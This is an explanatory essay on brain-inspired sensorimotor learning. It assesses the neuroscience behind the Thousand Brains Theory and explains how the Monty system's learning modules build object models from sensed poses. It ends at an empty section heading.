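# Brain-inspired sensorimotor learning: could it produce AI that learns autonomously, and what would that mean for AI timelines?

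## What the proposal is, and what "learning autonomously" means

Brain-inspired sensorimotor learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a machine learns about the world by sensing it and moving through it. The machine's design imitates the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which is about 2.5 millimetres thick in humans and central to perception, planning and language. Some neuroscientists think that the neocortex repeats one small circuit, the cortical column, many thousands of times. Each column is a narrow vertical patch that runs through the thickness of the sheet.

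In its simplest form, the proposal is to work out what a single column does, write software that does the same, give it sensors and a way to move, and connect many copies. The result should learn about the world as an infant does, by looking at things and handling them, without anyone preparing lessons. The best-developed attempt is Monty, an open-source program from the Thousand Brains Project, a small non-profit that grew out of the company Numenta. In a press release about the project, Numenta described an AI that learns through active interaction with the world, "just like children do".

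Monty copies the principle of the column but contains no simulated neurons. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* distinguishes the Thousand Brains Theory, which is a theory of how the neocortex works, from thousand-brains systems, which are any AI systems designed to operate on the theory's principles. Monty is the first of these systems. The distinction matters for interpreting evidence, because Monty could turn out to be useful engineering even if the theory is wrong about the neocortex, and Monty's failure would not show that the theory is wrong.

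### How most AI systems learn now

Most current AI systems are neural networks: layers of simple arithmetic units, joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) are adjustable numbers. Training means finding good values for the weights. In the classic case engineers start from labelled data, which are examples that come with the right answer attached, such as a photograph with the word "mug". The network produces a guess, and a formula scores how far the guess lies from the answer. This score is the loss, $L$. The back-propagation algorithm then works out how the loss would change if each weight $w$ changed slightly, and every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

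$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a large network needs a very large number of steps.

AI training depends less on labels than it once did. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, so the text supplies the answers. People then rate the model's replies. Learning without labels therefore does little to distinguish sensorimotor learning from mainstream AI.

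Forgetting is the harder problem. Each step of gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples to represent everything the network should know. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works when the examples are independent draws from a fixed pool, but real-world data rarely arrives that way. Someone might see only a kitchen for ten minutes and then only a street. If a network trains on kitchens and then only on streets, the later steps adjust the weights to lower the loss on streets. The network used the same weights for kitchens, and nothing holds them at the values kitchens required, so it loses what it learned about kitchens. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. Engineers usually work around it by mixing old examples with new ones or by training a fresh model, and they normally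 freeze the weights before release.

### Four tests

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, start with a toddler who has a new toy. She may poke at it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions, or pause and imagine what else the toy could do, and she switches between these on her own. The researchers argue that in current AI, people manage the learning. Engineers collect and filter the data, decide which kind of training comes first, watch the performance measures and step in when something goes wrong. Learning is "outsourced" to human experts, and once the model is in use it learns essentially nothing. They say current systems lack the ability to select their own training data, switch between ways of learning, and sense how well they are doing. They acknowledge recent methods that let a model adapt while it is running,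 but regard them as minor variations on a rigid system.

That is a demanding standard, and a machine can meet part of it. It helps to split "autonomous learning" into four tests:

1. *Learning without labels.* The system builds its knowledge from what it senses, and nobody tells it what it is looking at.
2. *Learning from a continuous stream without forgetting.* Data arrive in whatever order the world delivers them, and new learning leaves the old largely intact.
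3. *Choosing one's own observations.* The system decides where to look or what to touch next, and the choice depends on what it already knows.
4. *Choosing what is worth learning.* The system decides which objects, skills or questions deserve its time.

Tests 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Turning a mug already in hand to look for a handle is a choice of what to observe, while picking up the mug and ignoring the spoon is a choice of what to learn.

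A one-year-old at breakfast passes all four tests. She reaches past the familiar spoon for a mug she has never seen, turns it over and puts a finger through the handle. Nobody tells her what it is. The next morning she recognizes the mug, and she still knows what to do with the spoon.

A neural network that learns by filling in blanked-out parts of photographs of the same mug needs no labels, so it passes the first test, but it fails the rest. A photographer chose every view, the engineers chose mugs as the subject, and if they go on to train the network on kettles alone, it will gradually forget mugs. A robot arm could instead choose its own observations. Suppose its programmers tell it that the object is a mug, and it then chooses to inspect the hidden side next because that view would reveal the most. It still depends on a label, the programmers set its task, and if an ordinary neural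 network holds its memory, it will forget mugs as readily as the first system does.

Monty's published record is mixed in this way. In their main experiments, Leadholm and colleagues gave Monty the true identity and orientation of each object while it was learning. They write that Monty can also learn without this information, by first trying to recognise what is in front of it, but they put such learning outside the scope of the paper. They also picked the objects, a standard set of household items. The experiments therefore mostly test forgetting and the choice of movements. They provide little evidence about whether Monty can learn without labels or decide what is worth learning, though the comparison with children may suggest otherwise.

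All four tests are matters of degree. The second cannot demand perfect retention, because human infants also lose abilities. Dupoux and colleagues note that infants can tell one monkey's face from another's at six months, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of that sensitivity. Independence from labels is also a matter of degree, since even a network that learns from raw pictures needs someone to assemble them and design the exercise, for example by choosing which parts to blank out. Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing autonomous learners with people on speed, for instance by the number of attempts needed to learn an unfamiliar video game or the hours of exposure needed to acquire a language.

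Children also start with inherited biases. Newborns already turn towards faces and speech, which helps determine what they learn from. A machine with an excellent learning rule but no such bias would lack this help, and the difference would matter most on the fourth test.

### A short history of the project

In 1957 the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle reported that neurons stacked vertically in the cortex tend to respond to the same kind of input. In an essay first published in 1978, he proposed that these columns are the basic unit of the whole neocortex and that all of its regions perform the same operation. Neuroscientists still argue about this. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded Palm Computing in the 1990s, took the idea into computing. Nellis's *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model* traces the handwriting recognition of the Palm Pilot, a handheld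 organiser, to his interest in neuroscience. In his book *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins argued that anyone who wants to build intelligent machines must first understand the neocortex. He co-founded Numenta in 2005, which is consistent with Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*, which gave the firm's age as 19 in June 2024. In 2019 Hawkins and his colleagues set out the Thousand Brains Theory, which holds that every column learns models of whole objects through movement and that the columns reach agreement by voting. His second book, *A Thousand Brains*, brought the theory to general readers in 2021, and the Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) dates the start of Monty's story to the same year.

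Numenta developed Monty internally for several years. In 2024 the Gates Foundation granted the company $2.7 million to turn the theory into software. Numenta released the code that November under a licence that permits commercial use, and a white paper describing the design came out in December. On 7 January 2025 Numenta (2025) announced that the project had become an independent non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, with the researcher Viviane Clay as executive director and seven full-time employees. The two organisations split the founding mission, with Numenta continuing to improve deep learning (the mainstream method of training many-layered neural networks) and the non-profit taking on sensorimotor AI. In its own announcement, the Thousand Brains Project said it left partly to protect the research from a corporate buyer who might shelve it.

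The Thousand Brains Project is a small team that is still building its platform. The first quantitative evaluation of Monty came out in July 2025. The project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) lists 197 merged code changes in the first quarter of 2026, along with a working prototype that uses the MuJoCo physics simulator and better modelling of objects made of other objects.

### Enough, or indispensable?

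Proponents of brain-inspired learning make two claims that often travel together, and a forecast has to treat them separately.

The sufficiency claim is that a machine that learns this way, with enough columns, sensors and experience, would be a general learning system, meaning one that can learn most of what people can learn without being redesigned for each task. Most forecasters use a wider term, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The necessity claim is that nothing will become a general learning system unless it learns this way. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, flapping is sufficient for flight, since birds fly that way, but it isn't necessary, since aeroplanes fly without it.

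The case for sufficiency rests on the uniformity of the neocortex. If one circuit handles sight, touch and language in people, then a machine that faithfully copies what the circuit computes ought to handle them too. The theory holds that a column stores what it senses in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. The argument depends on the theory's boldest proposal, repeated by Leadholm and colleagues, that reference frames also serve for abstract concepts of society and mathematics. Their experiments concern cups, tools and food packaging, so extending the results to mathematics is a long extrapolation, supported so far almost entirely by theory.

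The controller that decides when to explore, plan and act lies outside the cortical column, and Dupoux and colleagues propose that evolution hardwired it. They think engineers would have to simulate millions of lifetimes to find a good controller by artificial evolution. If they are right, a perfect copy of the cortical learning rule would still lack most of what the fourth test requires.

On necessity, the developers write in the Thousand Brains Project's FAQ that they see limited evidence that deep learning can produce world models (internal models that predict what a system will sense next) good enough for true machine intelligence. They point to networks that classify objects by texture more than by shape, to invented facts, and to generated pictures of hands with inconsistent numbers of fingers. These were real faults, but they don't show that deep learning is unable to correct them.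 Newer image generators, for example, get hands right far more often.

The claim of necessity also has a narrow and a broad version, and much of the apparent support for the Thousand Brains Project is for the broad one. The narrow version is that a general learning system must follow the plan of the cortical column. The broad version is only that it must learn autonomously, by whatever means. Dupoux and colleagues call autonomous learning essential for reliable AI in the real world, but they would build it largely from deep-learning parts and say they do not feel bound to replicate nature. LeCun's well-known doubts about language models therefore do not directly support Monty. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several researchers who have left leading AI companies to look for something better than larger language models, but their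 views do not directly support Monty either. They suspect that something is missing and disagree about what it is.

The two claims affect a forecast differently. If column-style learning is sufficient but not necessary, it is an additional route to general learning systems, which can bring their arrival forward or make no difference. If it is necessary, the other routes will not work, and anyone who was counting on them should expect a later date. The broad version of necessity can also delay a forecast. Dupoux and colleagues judge that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away", and a reader who accepts both that judgement and broad necessity must expect general learning systems to be decades away too. The judgement is a single sentence near the end of their paper, with no calculation behind it. As for broad necessity, Transformer's survey found little hard evidence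 that scaling existing methods is about to stop working, and the case that it must stop short of general intelligence still rests largely on a hunch.

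## Whether the neocortex repeats one learning algorithm

The sufficiency claim needs the neocortex to run much the same learning procedure everywhere. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that it does, from four premises:

1. *Similar tissue.* The detailed circuitry looks much alike in the regions that handle vision, touch and language.
2. *Interchangeable tissue.* A region that loses its usual input can take up a different job.
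3. *Fast growth.* The human neocortex expanded within a few million years. That gave evolution time to make more copies of an existing circuit, but probably not to invent many new ones.
4. *Unfamiliar skills.* People write software and make ice cream, and evolution prepared nobody for either.

Hawkins concludes that most of the complexity of an adult neocortex comes from what it has learned. The same is true of artificial neural networks, where training with gradient descent, a rule that fits on one line, produces intricate feature detectors that nobody designed. If the cortex is similar, researchers need only its learning algorithm and can skip working out how an adult brain parses speech, because the algorithm would build the speech machinery from experience.

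If the neocortex is uniform, engineers have one circuit to understand instead of one for each of the roughly 180 areas that anatomists distinguish in the human cortex, though that circuit and its algorithm could still be very complicated.

### How alike the tissue is

Most of the neocortex has six layers of cells with broadly similar connections between them. Hawkins accepts that some regions have more of certain cells than others, and that a few contain a cell type that is missing elsewhere. The primary motor cortex, for instance, has a layer 4 so thin that anatomists long described it as absent. This is a difficulty for the Thousand Brains Theory, which says that sensed features arrive in layer 4 of every column.

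The column has fared worse than the layers. Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed half a century of research and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, traces their case to ambiguous definitions, conflicting evidence and comparisons between species. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe three problems that have outlasted improvements in method:

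- *Missing boundaries.* Neurons' responses change abruptly about every half millimetre across the cortex, but stained tissue shows no edges there. Mountcastle later proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, held together by strong vertical connections. Better measurements then showed that about 90% of the synapses (the junctions between neurons) link to cells more than 100 micrometres away from the minicolumn.
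- *Areas without columns.* In the primary auditory cortex, orderly maps of sound features are often confined to particular layers. In a visual area that handles motion, cells sensitive to depth lie in patches.
- *Variation between animals.* Rats and squirrels have cells tuned to the orientation of an edge, but they don't have the orientation columns found in cats and monkeys.

Squirrel monkeys vary in whether they have ocular dominance columns, which are bands of cells driven mainly by one eye. About 30% of those examined have none, and *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* (2021) describes a monkey with clear columns in only part of its primary visual cortex. Researchers originally presumed that these columns serve three-dimensional vision, but neurons in a squirrel monkey's visual cortex appeared capable of supporting it anyway.

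The list of animals known to have columns is still changing. *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species* (2024) describes the long-held belief that rodents lack these columns, but *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports a column-like arrangement in mice. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) describes column-like patterns in the echidna and the platypus too, though most examples come from primary sensory areas. These findings don't establish what a column does.

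The objections weaken the case for the column as a physical unit more than the case for a common algorithm. If a rat's cells can detect the orientation of edges without forming columns, the computation doesn't need columns. Some neuroscientists prefer to speak of a canonical microcircuit, a standard pattern of connections among types of neuron with no fixed borders. They worked it out in the visual cortex of cats, and Haueis and Margulies regard its presence in all mammals as an open question. Horton and Adams doubt that a common unit is worth looking for, and expect each area to need its own painstaking description. A microcircuit would be enough for Monty if it did the same job everywhere, because Monty's learning modules imitate what a column supposedly computes and don't depend on its borders.

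### Rewired brains

In the best-known rewiring experiments, surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells tuned to the orientation of visual edges, although the map was less orderly than in normal visual cortex. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex responds to touch and, in some who navigate by clicking their tongues, to echoes. *The brain as a universal learning machine*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the claim that such findings are decisive evidence against the idea that the brain has intricate innate circuitry for each task.

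The ferret experiments do rule out a cortex in which every region can perform only its inherited function. But the same discussion contains the objection that specialised regions sit in much the same places in different people, and even in different species. A uniform cortex could produce that pattern, because the nerves from the eyes arrive at the same spot in everyone, but so could a cortex whose regions start out somewhat different. The ferret experiments don't show which explanation is right. They also swapped one sense for another, which is a smaller change than turning a sensory area into one that plans.

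### Fast growth and unfamiliar skills

The argument from fast growth covers only the last few million years. Mammals had existed for far longer, and their cortical regions could already have diverged. Evolution can also alter a region without producing a new circuit, by changing the number of cells, their connections to other regions or how long they stay easy to modify. The human cerebellum and thalamus, which are much older than the neocortex, expanded along with it.

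People's ability to learn unfamiliar skills, such as programming, is the weakest support for a single algorithm. It shows that the brain as a whole can learn very widely, which nobody disputes. A brain with a dozen different learning circuits might also learn to program. Large language models can learn to program too, and Adam Marblestone's Asterisk essay *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* says that the transformer, the network design behind them, "owes little to the brain". Skill at programming therefore gives no reason to favour one algorithm over another.

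### Birds, and Byrnes's wider learner

Crows make tools without a six-layered neocortex. They have a related structure, the pallium, whose neurons are arranged differently. When the researcher Tegan McCaslin tried to compare birds with primates that have the same number of neurons in these structures, she found no obvious difference in intelligence. Such comparisons are rough, since tests suited to a monkey may not suit a crow, but they make it hard to argue that intelligent behaviour requires six layers.

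Birds are less of a problem for the idea of a common algorithm. A circuit's computation depends on its types of neuron and the connections between them, so the same circuit could be arranged differently in space. Neuroscientists have found suggestive similarities between the wiring of the bird pallium and that of the neocortex.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a version of the argument that accommodates birds. He proposes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch. That part starts with nothing useful in it, like a network with random weights or an empty memory, and becomes useful through experience. He calls it the "learning subsystem", and it includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and several other structures. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, was hard-wired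 by evolution and supplies motivation.

Byrnes's proposal covers far more of the brain than Hawkins's, but it requires less similarity between regions. The cerebellum can run a different algorithm from the neocortex as long as both start out empty. A region that starts empty can still have strong biases. For example, an image-recognition network may begin with random weights, but its layout biases it towards patterns among neighbouring pixels. Differences in cell types between cortical regions could be biases of this sort, suited to the data each region usually receives.

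Marblestone sees support for Byrnes's theory in a 2023 survey of the mouse brain. Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory puts most of the special-purpose design. The support is indirect because a region with few cell types can still have intricate innate wiring.

Critics have also asked when the brain counts as "initialised". Neurons migrate, synapses form and the senses begin transmitting in overlapping stages, so no single moment separates construction from learning. For an engineer, it is more useful to ask whether a program that does what the cortex does, and works for the same reasons, could start without built-in knowledge. Nobody has written such a program, so the answer is still a matter of judgement.

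### What the Thousand Brains Theory adds

Cortical uniformity leaves open what the common algorithm is. The Thousand Brains Theory proposes a specific circuit. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) describes a column 300 to 600 micrometres across that receives input about what its patch of skin or retina senses and how that patch is moving. Cells in layer 4 register the sensed feature, cells in layer 6 represent its location on the object, and connections between the two layers store the pairing. Cells in layer 3 stay active while the sensor moves, and together they represent the whole object.

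The location signal is the most distinctive part. As a rat walks around a room, grid cells in its entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced points on the floor. Their combined activity tracks the rat's position by adding up its movements, a process called path integration. Hawkins and colleagues propose that every column contains similar cells, which track, for example, the position of a fingertip on a mug. Their argument starts from people's ability to predict what they will feel when a finger moves across a familiar object, which seems to require knowing where the finger is. They think evolution more likely reused the complicated mechanism found in grid cells than produced a second one.

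Researchers have found grid-like signals in the neocortex outside the entorhinal region, with evidence ranging from single-neuron recordings to brain scans of people thinking about concepts or social relations. The closest match to the theory is a 2025 preprint by Yu and colleagues, who had people work with coloured circles arranged inside a larger object and found grid-like activity in the parietal cortex that encoded where the circles lay relative to one another. Hawkins and colleagues write that this representation enabled people to generalise rapidly, but the preprint's title states that the code "lags rapid behavioral transfer", which makes it doubtful that the code caused the fast learning.

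None of this work has shown such signals in every column or traced them to layer 6. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that both claims lack conclusive evidence, and explain why it is hard to get. Experimenters would have to record many deep cells while an awake animal explored an object it knew well. Identifying a grid cell usually takes minutes of recording, far longer than most animals spend on one object, and in three dimensions the firing pattern may not look like a grid.

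The researchers would count the discovery of cortical grid cells as strong support but would not consider the theory refuted if the cells were absent, because columns might track location in some other way. That is reasonable, but it makes the central claim about reference frames hard to disprove.

The theory also differs from the textbook account of vision, in which early areas detect edges and only later areas recognise objects. Hawkins once held a similar view. According to a LessWrong *Book Review* of *On Intelligence*, he described a hierarchy that turns signals about particular places in the field of view into concepts such as "chair". He and his colleagues now argue that columns in every region, including the primary visual cortex, learn models of whole objects.

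Experimenters can decode complex objects from activity in early sensory areas. The usual explanation is that higher areas send the information back. Hawkins and colleagues cite border-ownership cells as evidence against this explanation. These cells respond to an edge differently depending on which side of it the object lies, and they react too quickly for feedback to be the whole explanation. But detecting which side of an edge belongs to an object is much simpler than modeling that object, so the observation gives the theory only modest support.

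The claim that every region has a motor output has stronger anatomical support. Large cells in layer 5 send fibres out of the neocortex to centres that control movement. Even visual areas send such fibres to a structure that directs the eyes. As far as anyone knows, every column has such an output. This anatomy doesn't show whether each column uses its output to pursue goals based on its own object models.

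### Hierarchy or heterarchy?

In a 2025 paper first circulated as *Hierarchy or heterarchy?* and revised in August 2026, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay discuss the long-range connections between columns, most of which the original theory had left unexplained. They call the neocortex a heterarchy, meaning that it has higher and lower regions but information also travels sideways and skips levels. The first and second visual areas both receive input through the thalamus, a structure beneath the cortex, so input can reach the second without passing through the first. The primary areas for sight, hearing and touch are also directly connected to one another in both directions.

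Other evidence also fits poorly with a simple hierarchy. Haueis and Margulies point out that V4, which is halfway up the traditional visual hierarchy, is among the best-connected areas in the macaque brain. They add that neuroscientists use "hierarchy" in two senses, one about what an area represents and the other about its influence on the network, and that both might be valid.

In the extended theory, hierarchical connections let columns learn objects made of other objects. When someone looks at a logo on a cup, a column in a lower region represents the logo while a connected column in a higher region represents the cup. The two columns learn to associate points on the logo with points on the cup, one location at a time. This would explain how people can quickly learn a logo that bends halfway along, which a single stored position and angle could not describe.

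Hawkins and colleagues also propose a new role for the thalamus. Tilting the head changes the angle at which an edge falls on the retina, but the cup still looks upright. They suggest that cells in the thalamus correct for the tilt by switching between inputs from several neighbouring retinal cells. They cite a 1999 experiment that tilted rhesus monkeys in a chair and found that some neurons in the primary visual cortex kept the same preferred edge orientation whatever the tilt. This is compatible with a correction in the thalamus but doesn't show that the correction happens there.

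Much of the proposal is unfinished. The researchers have no detailed account of how the thalamus would compute the angle of the logo relative to the cup, and they call their account of relative size a best guess. They say they have not yet tested their ideas about compound objects in computational models. They build the theory mainly from primary and secondary sensory areas and extend it to the whole neocortex. That extension relies on cortical uniformity, so the paper can't serve as independent evidence for it.

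### What a wiring map can settle

A connectome, a map of the connections between individual neurons, is the most direct way to compare circuits. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published one for about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). The team recorded some 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged nearly 28,000 slices of the tissue with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

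Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map to show that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. For each of 148 neurons whose wiring people had checked by hand, they compared its partners with cells that came within 5 micrometres of its outgoing fibre but formed no synapse with it. The rule held within and between layers, and within and between visual areas, including for feedback connections.

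The wiring rule applies across areas, as it should if the cortex is uniform. But the result comes from a single mouse, and all four areas in the map handle vision, so it can't show that the circuits for touch or planning follow the same rule.

Ding and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, on a simple classification task. The networks developed a similarly strong preference for connecting similar units, and cutting these connections hurt performance more than cutting random ones. So a wiring pattern found across visual areas can arise in an artificial network with no columns or object-centred locations, and finding it in mice doesn't favour the Thousand Brains Theory over more conventional accounts.

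A connectome also records only which synapses existed when the animal died, so researchers have to infer the rule that strengthened or weakened them. The MICrONS mouse ran on a treadmill with its head fixed and handled no objects, so the recordings can't provide the test of location signals that Hawkins and colleagues want.

Maps like this could test one of their anatomical predictions, that certain feedback fibres form tightly focused synapses in layer 6 of the lower region only where the two columns receive input from overlapping patches of the retina or skin. If such synapses regularly linked columns without that overlap, that would be evidence against the proposed mechanism for learning compound objects. Comparable maps of touch, motor and frontal areas in several animals would be a more useful next step for testing cortical uniformity itself.

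### If uniformity is only partly true

The evidence fits a cortex whose regions share a general plan and differ in their settings. Engineers could take the same approach, building one learning module and adjusting its inputs, memory or connections for different jobs, which would be far less work than designing each module from scratch. Monty's layout already allows for irregular wiring. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes learning modules that can skip levels and exchange votes across them. Each module is a complete sensorimotor unit with its own motor output.

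Nobody knows in advance which differences between cortical regions matter. If language depends on some peculiarity of the regions that handle it, a module that handles cups well could still fail at grammar. Success in one domain is therefore weak evidence of success in the next, and developers have to test the module in each domain with as little redesign as possible. They also have to copy more than the cortical column, because the extended theory assigns essential functions to the thalamus.

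Even if the cortex were fully uniform, Monty might not be the right way to imitate it. Marblestone accepts broad uniformity in his essay, but he thinks modern AI has already largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that engineers should study the signals in the brain that determine what it learns. An engineer who agreed with him could use a conventional neural network in place of the cortex and focus on the signals that train it.

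## How a learning module builds a model of an object by moving over it

Monty's developers did the opposite of what Marblestone's argument suggests. They left out conventional neural networks and wrote a new learning procedure that is essentially a few lines of geometry. At each step, the program works out where its sensor is on the object and records what the sensor detected there.

### The parts and the messages between them

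Monty has three kinds of components. A sensor module turns raw data from one small sensor into a standard message. A learning module, the counterpart of a cortical column, builds models of objects from these messages and later uses the models to recognize objects. The motor system moves the sensors. All three communicate in one message format, the Cortical Messaging Protocol, and only the motor system's final commands depend on the particular eye or arm that carries them out.

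A message consists of a pose (a location and an orientation) and some optional features, such as colour. In slightly simplified notation, Leadholm and colleagues define the message at step $t$ as

$$\phi_t = \{x^B_t,\; R^B_t,\; n_t\}$$

where $x^B_t$ is the location, $R^B_t$ is the orientation and $n_t$ stands for the other features. The superscript $B$ means that the pose is in a body-centred coordinate system, which all the components share. Without it, two learning modules attached to different sensors could not tell how far apart their readings were.

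In the forum discussion of *2021/11*, the Thousand Brains Project's recorded introduction to what its developers then called the "AI bus", a team member explains that there is no single channel for the whole system. Any learning module can send or receive messages, and the wiring determines where they go. A module's output has the same form as its input, so one module can feed another. In principle, a touch sensor could also replace a camera without any change to the learning module, but the published experiments used only simulated cameras that record colour and depth.

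Each camera sees a zoomed-in patch of 64 by 64 pixels. From those 4,096 pixels the sensor module reports on a single point at the centre:

- *Location.* The point's position in three dimensions.
- *Surface orientation.* Three perpendicular directions. One is the surface normal, which points straight out of the surface, and the other two are the directions in which the surface bends most and least. On the side of a mug, they run around the mug and up it.
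- *Curvature.* How sharply the surface bends in those two directions.
- *Colour.* Hue, saturation and brightness.

The sensor module still needs the surrounding pixels, because it can't measure how a surface bends using only one point. A flat surface doesn't bend more in one direction than in any other, so the module has to flag the two curvature directions as undefined.

One such reading gives very little information about the object, since a red, gently curved point could belong to a mug or a bowl. Leadholm and colleagues chose this narrow input to force the system to rely on how readings are arranged in space. They also decided in advance that Monty would use surface orientation, curvature and colour as features, whereas a deep network learns for itself which visual patterns are useful.

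The sensor can move in two ways. The "distant agent" swivels in place like an eye, and during learning it scans the object in a spiral. The "surface agent" moves like a fingertip, keeping close to the surface and tending to follow prominent curves such as a rim or handle. Only its movement resembles touch, since it also receives colour and depth from a camera.

### From readings to a model

Suppose that the learning module already has the object's orientation, written $Q$. This is the rotation that takes directions in the object's own reference frame to directions in the body-centred system. Learning then goes as follows:

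1. *Open a reference frame.* For a new object, the module creates an empty three-dimensional coordinate system. It can put the first reading anywhere, because only relative positions matter.
2. *Compute the movement.* The module subtracts the previous location from the current one: $v^B_t = x^B_t - x^B_{t-1}$.
3. *Rotate the movement into the object's frame.* Undoing the object's rotation gives $v^M_t = Q^{-1} v^B_t$, where $M$ stands for the frame of the model.
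4. *Update the location.* The module adds the movement to its last position on the object: $x^M_t = x^M_{t-1} + v^M_t$. This is path integration.
5. *Store the reading.* The module rotates the surface orientation in the same way, $R^M_t = Q^{-1} R^B_t$, and stores it together with the location and the other features.

After many steps, the model of object $m$ is a set of triples:

$$\mathcal{M}^m = \{(x^M_i,\; R^M_i,\; n_i)\}$$

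Each triple records a place on the object, which way the surface faces there, and what else the sensor found. None of them records the object's overall orientation, so the model is the same whichever way up the object was.

The Thousand Brains Project's *How Learning Modules Work* describes how the software does this. The module first stores readings in a buffer, which acts as a short-term memory. At the end of an episode (one session with one object), it uses the buffer to update its long-term memory, which stores each object as a graph. The triples are the graph's nodes, and links between neighbouring nodes record the displacement from one to the next.

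The module drops a reading if it closely resembles a stored one in location, orientation and features. The stored points are therefore dense where the surface changes quickly, such as where a handle joins a mug, and sparse on a flat side.

The documentation also describes a more restricted model, which sorts readings into a grid of small cubes, averages the readings in each cube, and keeps only the cubes with the most readings. If the grid is 10 centimetres across with four cubes along each side, each cube is 2.5 centimetres wide, and the model can't distinguish places within it. If more than a tenth of the readings fall outside the grid, the module can't store the object. These limits are meant to make the system represent large things as arrangements of smaller ones. For example, a module with a fine grid might learn a die and one with a coarse grid might learn a house.

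The developers don't think the brain stores explicit graphs. They use graphs because people can inspect and debug them. The Thousand Brains Project says in its FAQ that it left out grid cells for the same reason, and Monty instead tracks locations by ordinary vector addition.

### A worked example

The procedure is easier to follow in two dimensions. Take a rectangular block lying on a table, seen from above, and suppose someone has turned it 90 degrees anticlockwise from the position that defines its reference frame. The sensor touches a red point on one edge and then moves 3 centimetres to the right, which is (3, 0) in body-centred coordinates. To convert the movement, the module turns it 90 degrees clockwise:

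$$Q^{-1} v^B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the block's own frame, the sensor has moved 3 centimetres down. If the module put the red point at (0, 0), the new point belongs at (0, −3). The sensor then goes round a corner, moving (1, −2). The same rotation turns this into (−2, −1), and adding it gives (−2, −4). The three readings and what the module stores are as follows, with distances in centimetres:

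| Reading | Location (body) | Surface faces (body) | Colour | Stored location | Stored direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 5) | up | red | (0, 0) | right |
| 2 | (13, 5) | up | blue | (0, −3) | right |
| 3 | (14, 3) | right | blue | (−2, −4) | down |

Now suppose someone turns the block back to its standard position. To get from the red point to the first blue one, the sensor has to move (0, −3) in body-centred coordinates. This movement needs no rotation, so the module again arrives at (0, −3), where the model already has a blue point, and adds nothing. If the module had stored the original movement without rotating it, the model would now contain two incompatible versions of the same edge. The second session also has to start from the right place in the existing frame, because only the first session's starting point is arbitrary.

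The module can use the stored points as a small world model. Given a planned movement from the red point, it can look up what it should sense on arrival. It can also start with a feature it needs to find and work out the movement that would reach it. The model covers only the places the sensor has visited, and three points describe a block poorly, so the software's exploration phase keeps the sensor moving for a set number of steps before the module stores a new object.

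### Why one reading is enough to store a point

By the time the module stores a reading, it has everything the triple needs, so it can write the whole triple at once:

$$\mathcal{M}^m \leftarrow \mathcal{M}^m \cup \{(x^M_t,\; R^M_t,\; n_t)\}$$

The module can add a point to its model of a mug without changing anything else in memory, including the other points in that model and its models of other objects, such as a spoon.

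Gradient descent can't normally do this, because the network uses the same weights for mugs and spoons. A step large enough to learn a new example in one go would disturb much of what the network has already learned, so engineers keep the steps small and repeat the examples many times.

Leadholm and colleagues describe Monty's rule as the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active at the same time. This is an analogy, because Monty currently has no modifiable weights, according to the FAQ, and instead adds a record to a list.

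Many simple programs can learn from a single example, such as one that saves each photograph it receives and compares new photographs with it, but such a program may fail when someone turns the object. Monty's advantage is the reference frame, which lets it combine readings from different viewpoints in one model and use that model at a new angle. The developers built in this frame, so Monty doesn't have to discover from data that space has three dimensions or that a rigid object keeps its shape when it turns. This accounts for much of its learning speed. The same assumptions would help less with a towel, which changes shape whenever someone picks it up.

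Back-propagation also solves credit assignment, the problem of finding which parts of a many-layered network caused an error. This problem barely arises when a single learning module learns a cup, but in a large hierarchy, a mistake at the top could come from a bad model several levels down. The Thousand Brains Project argues in its FAQ that credit assignment will matter less in Monty than in a deep network, because every module can have its own sensory input and check its own predictions. It compares this with reading, where children learn letters before words. The argument is plausible for skills that divide clearly into layers, but Leadholm and colleagues did not test Monty on objects made of other objects, so their experiments don't show whether local learning is enough for such objects.

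### What Monty shares with robot mapping

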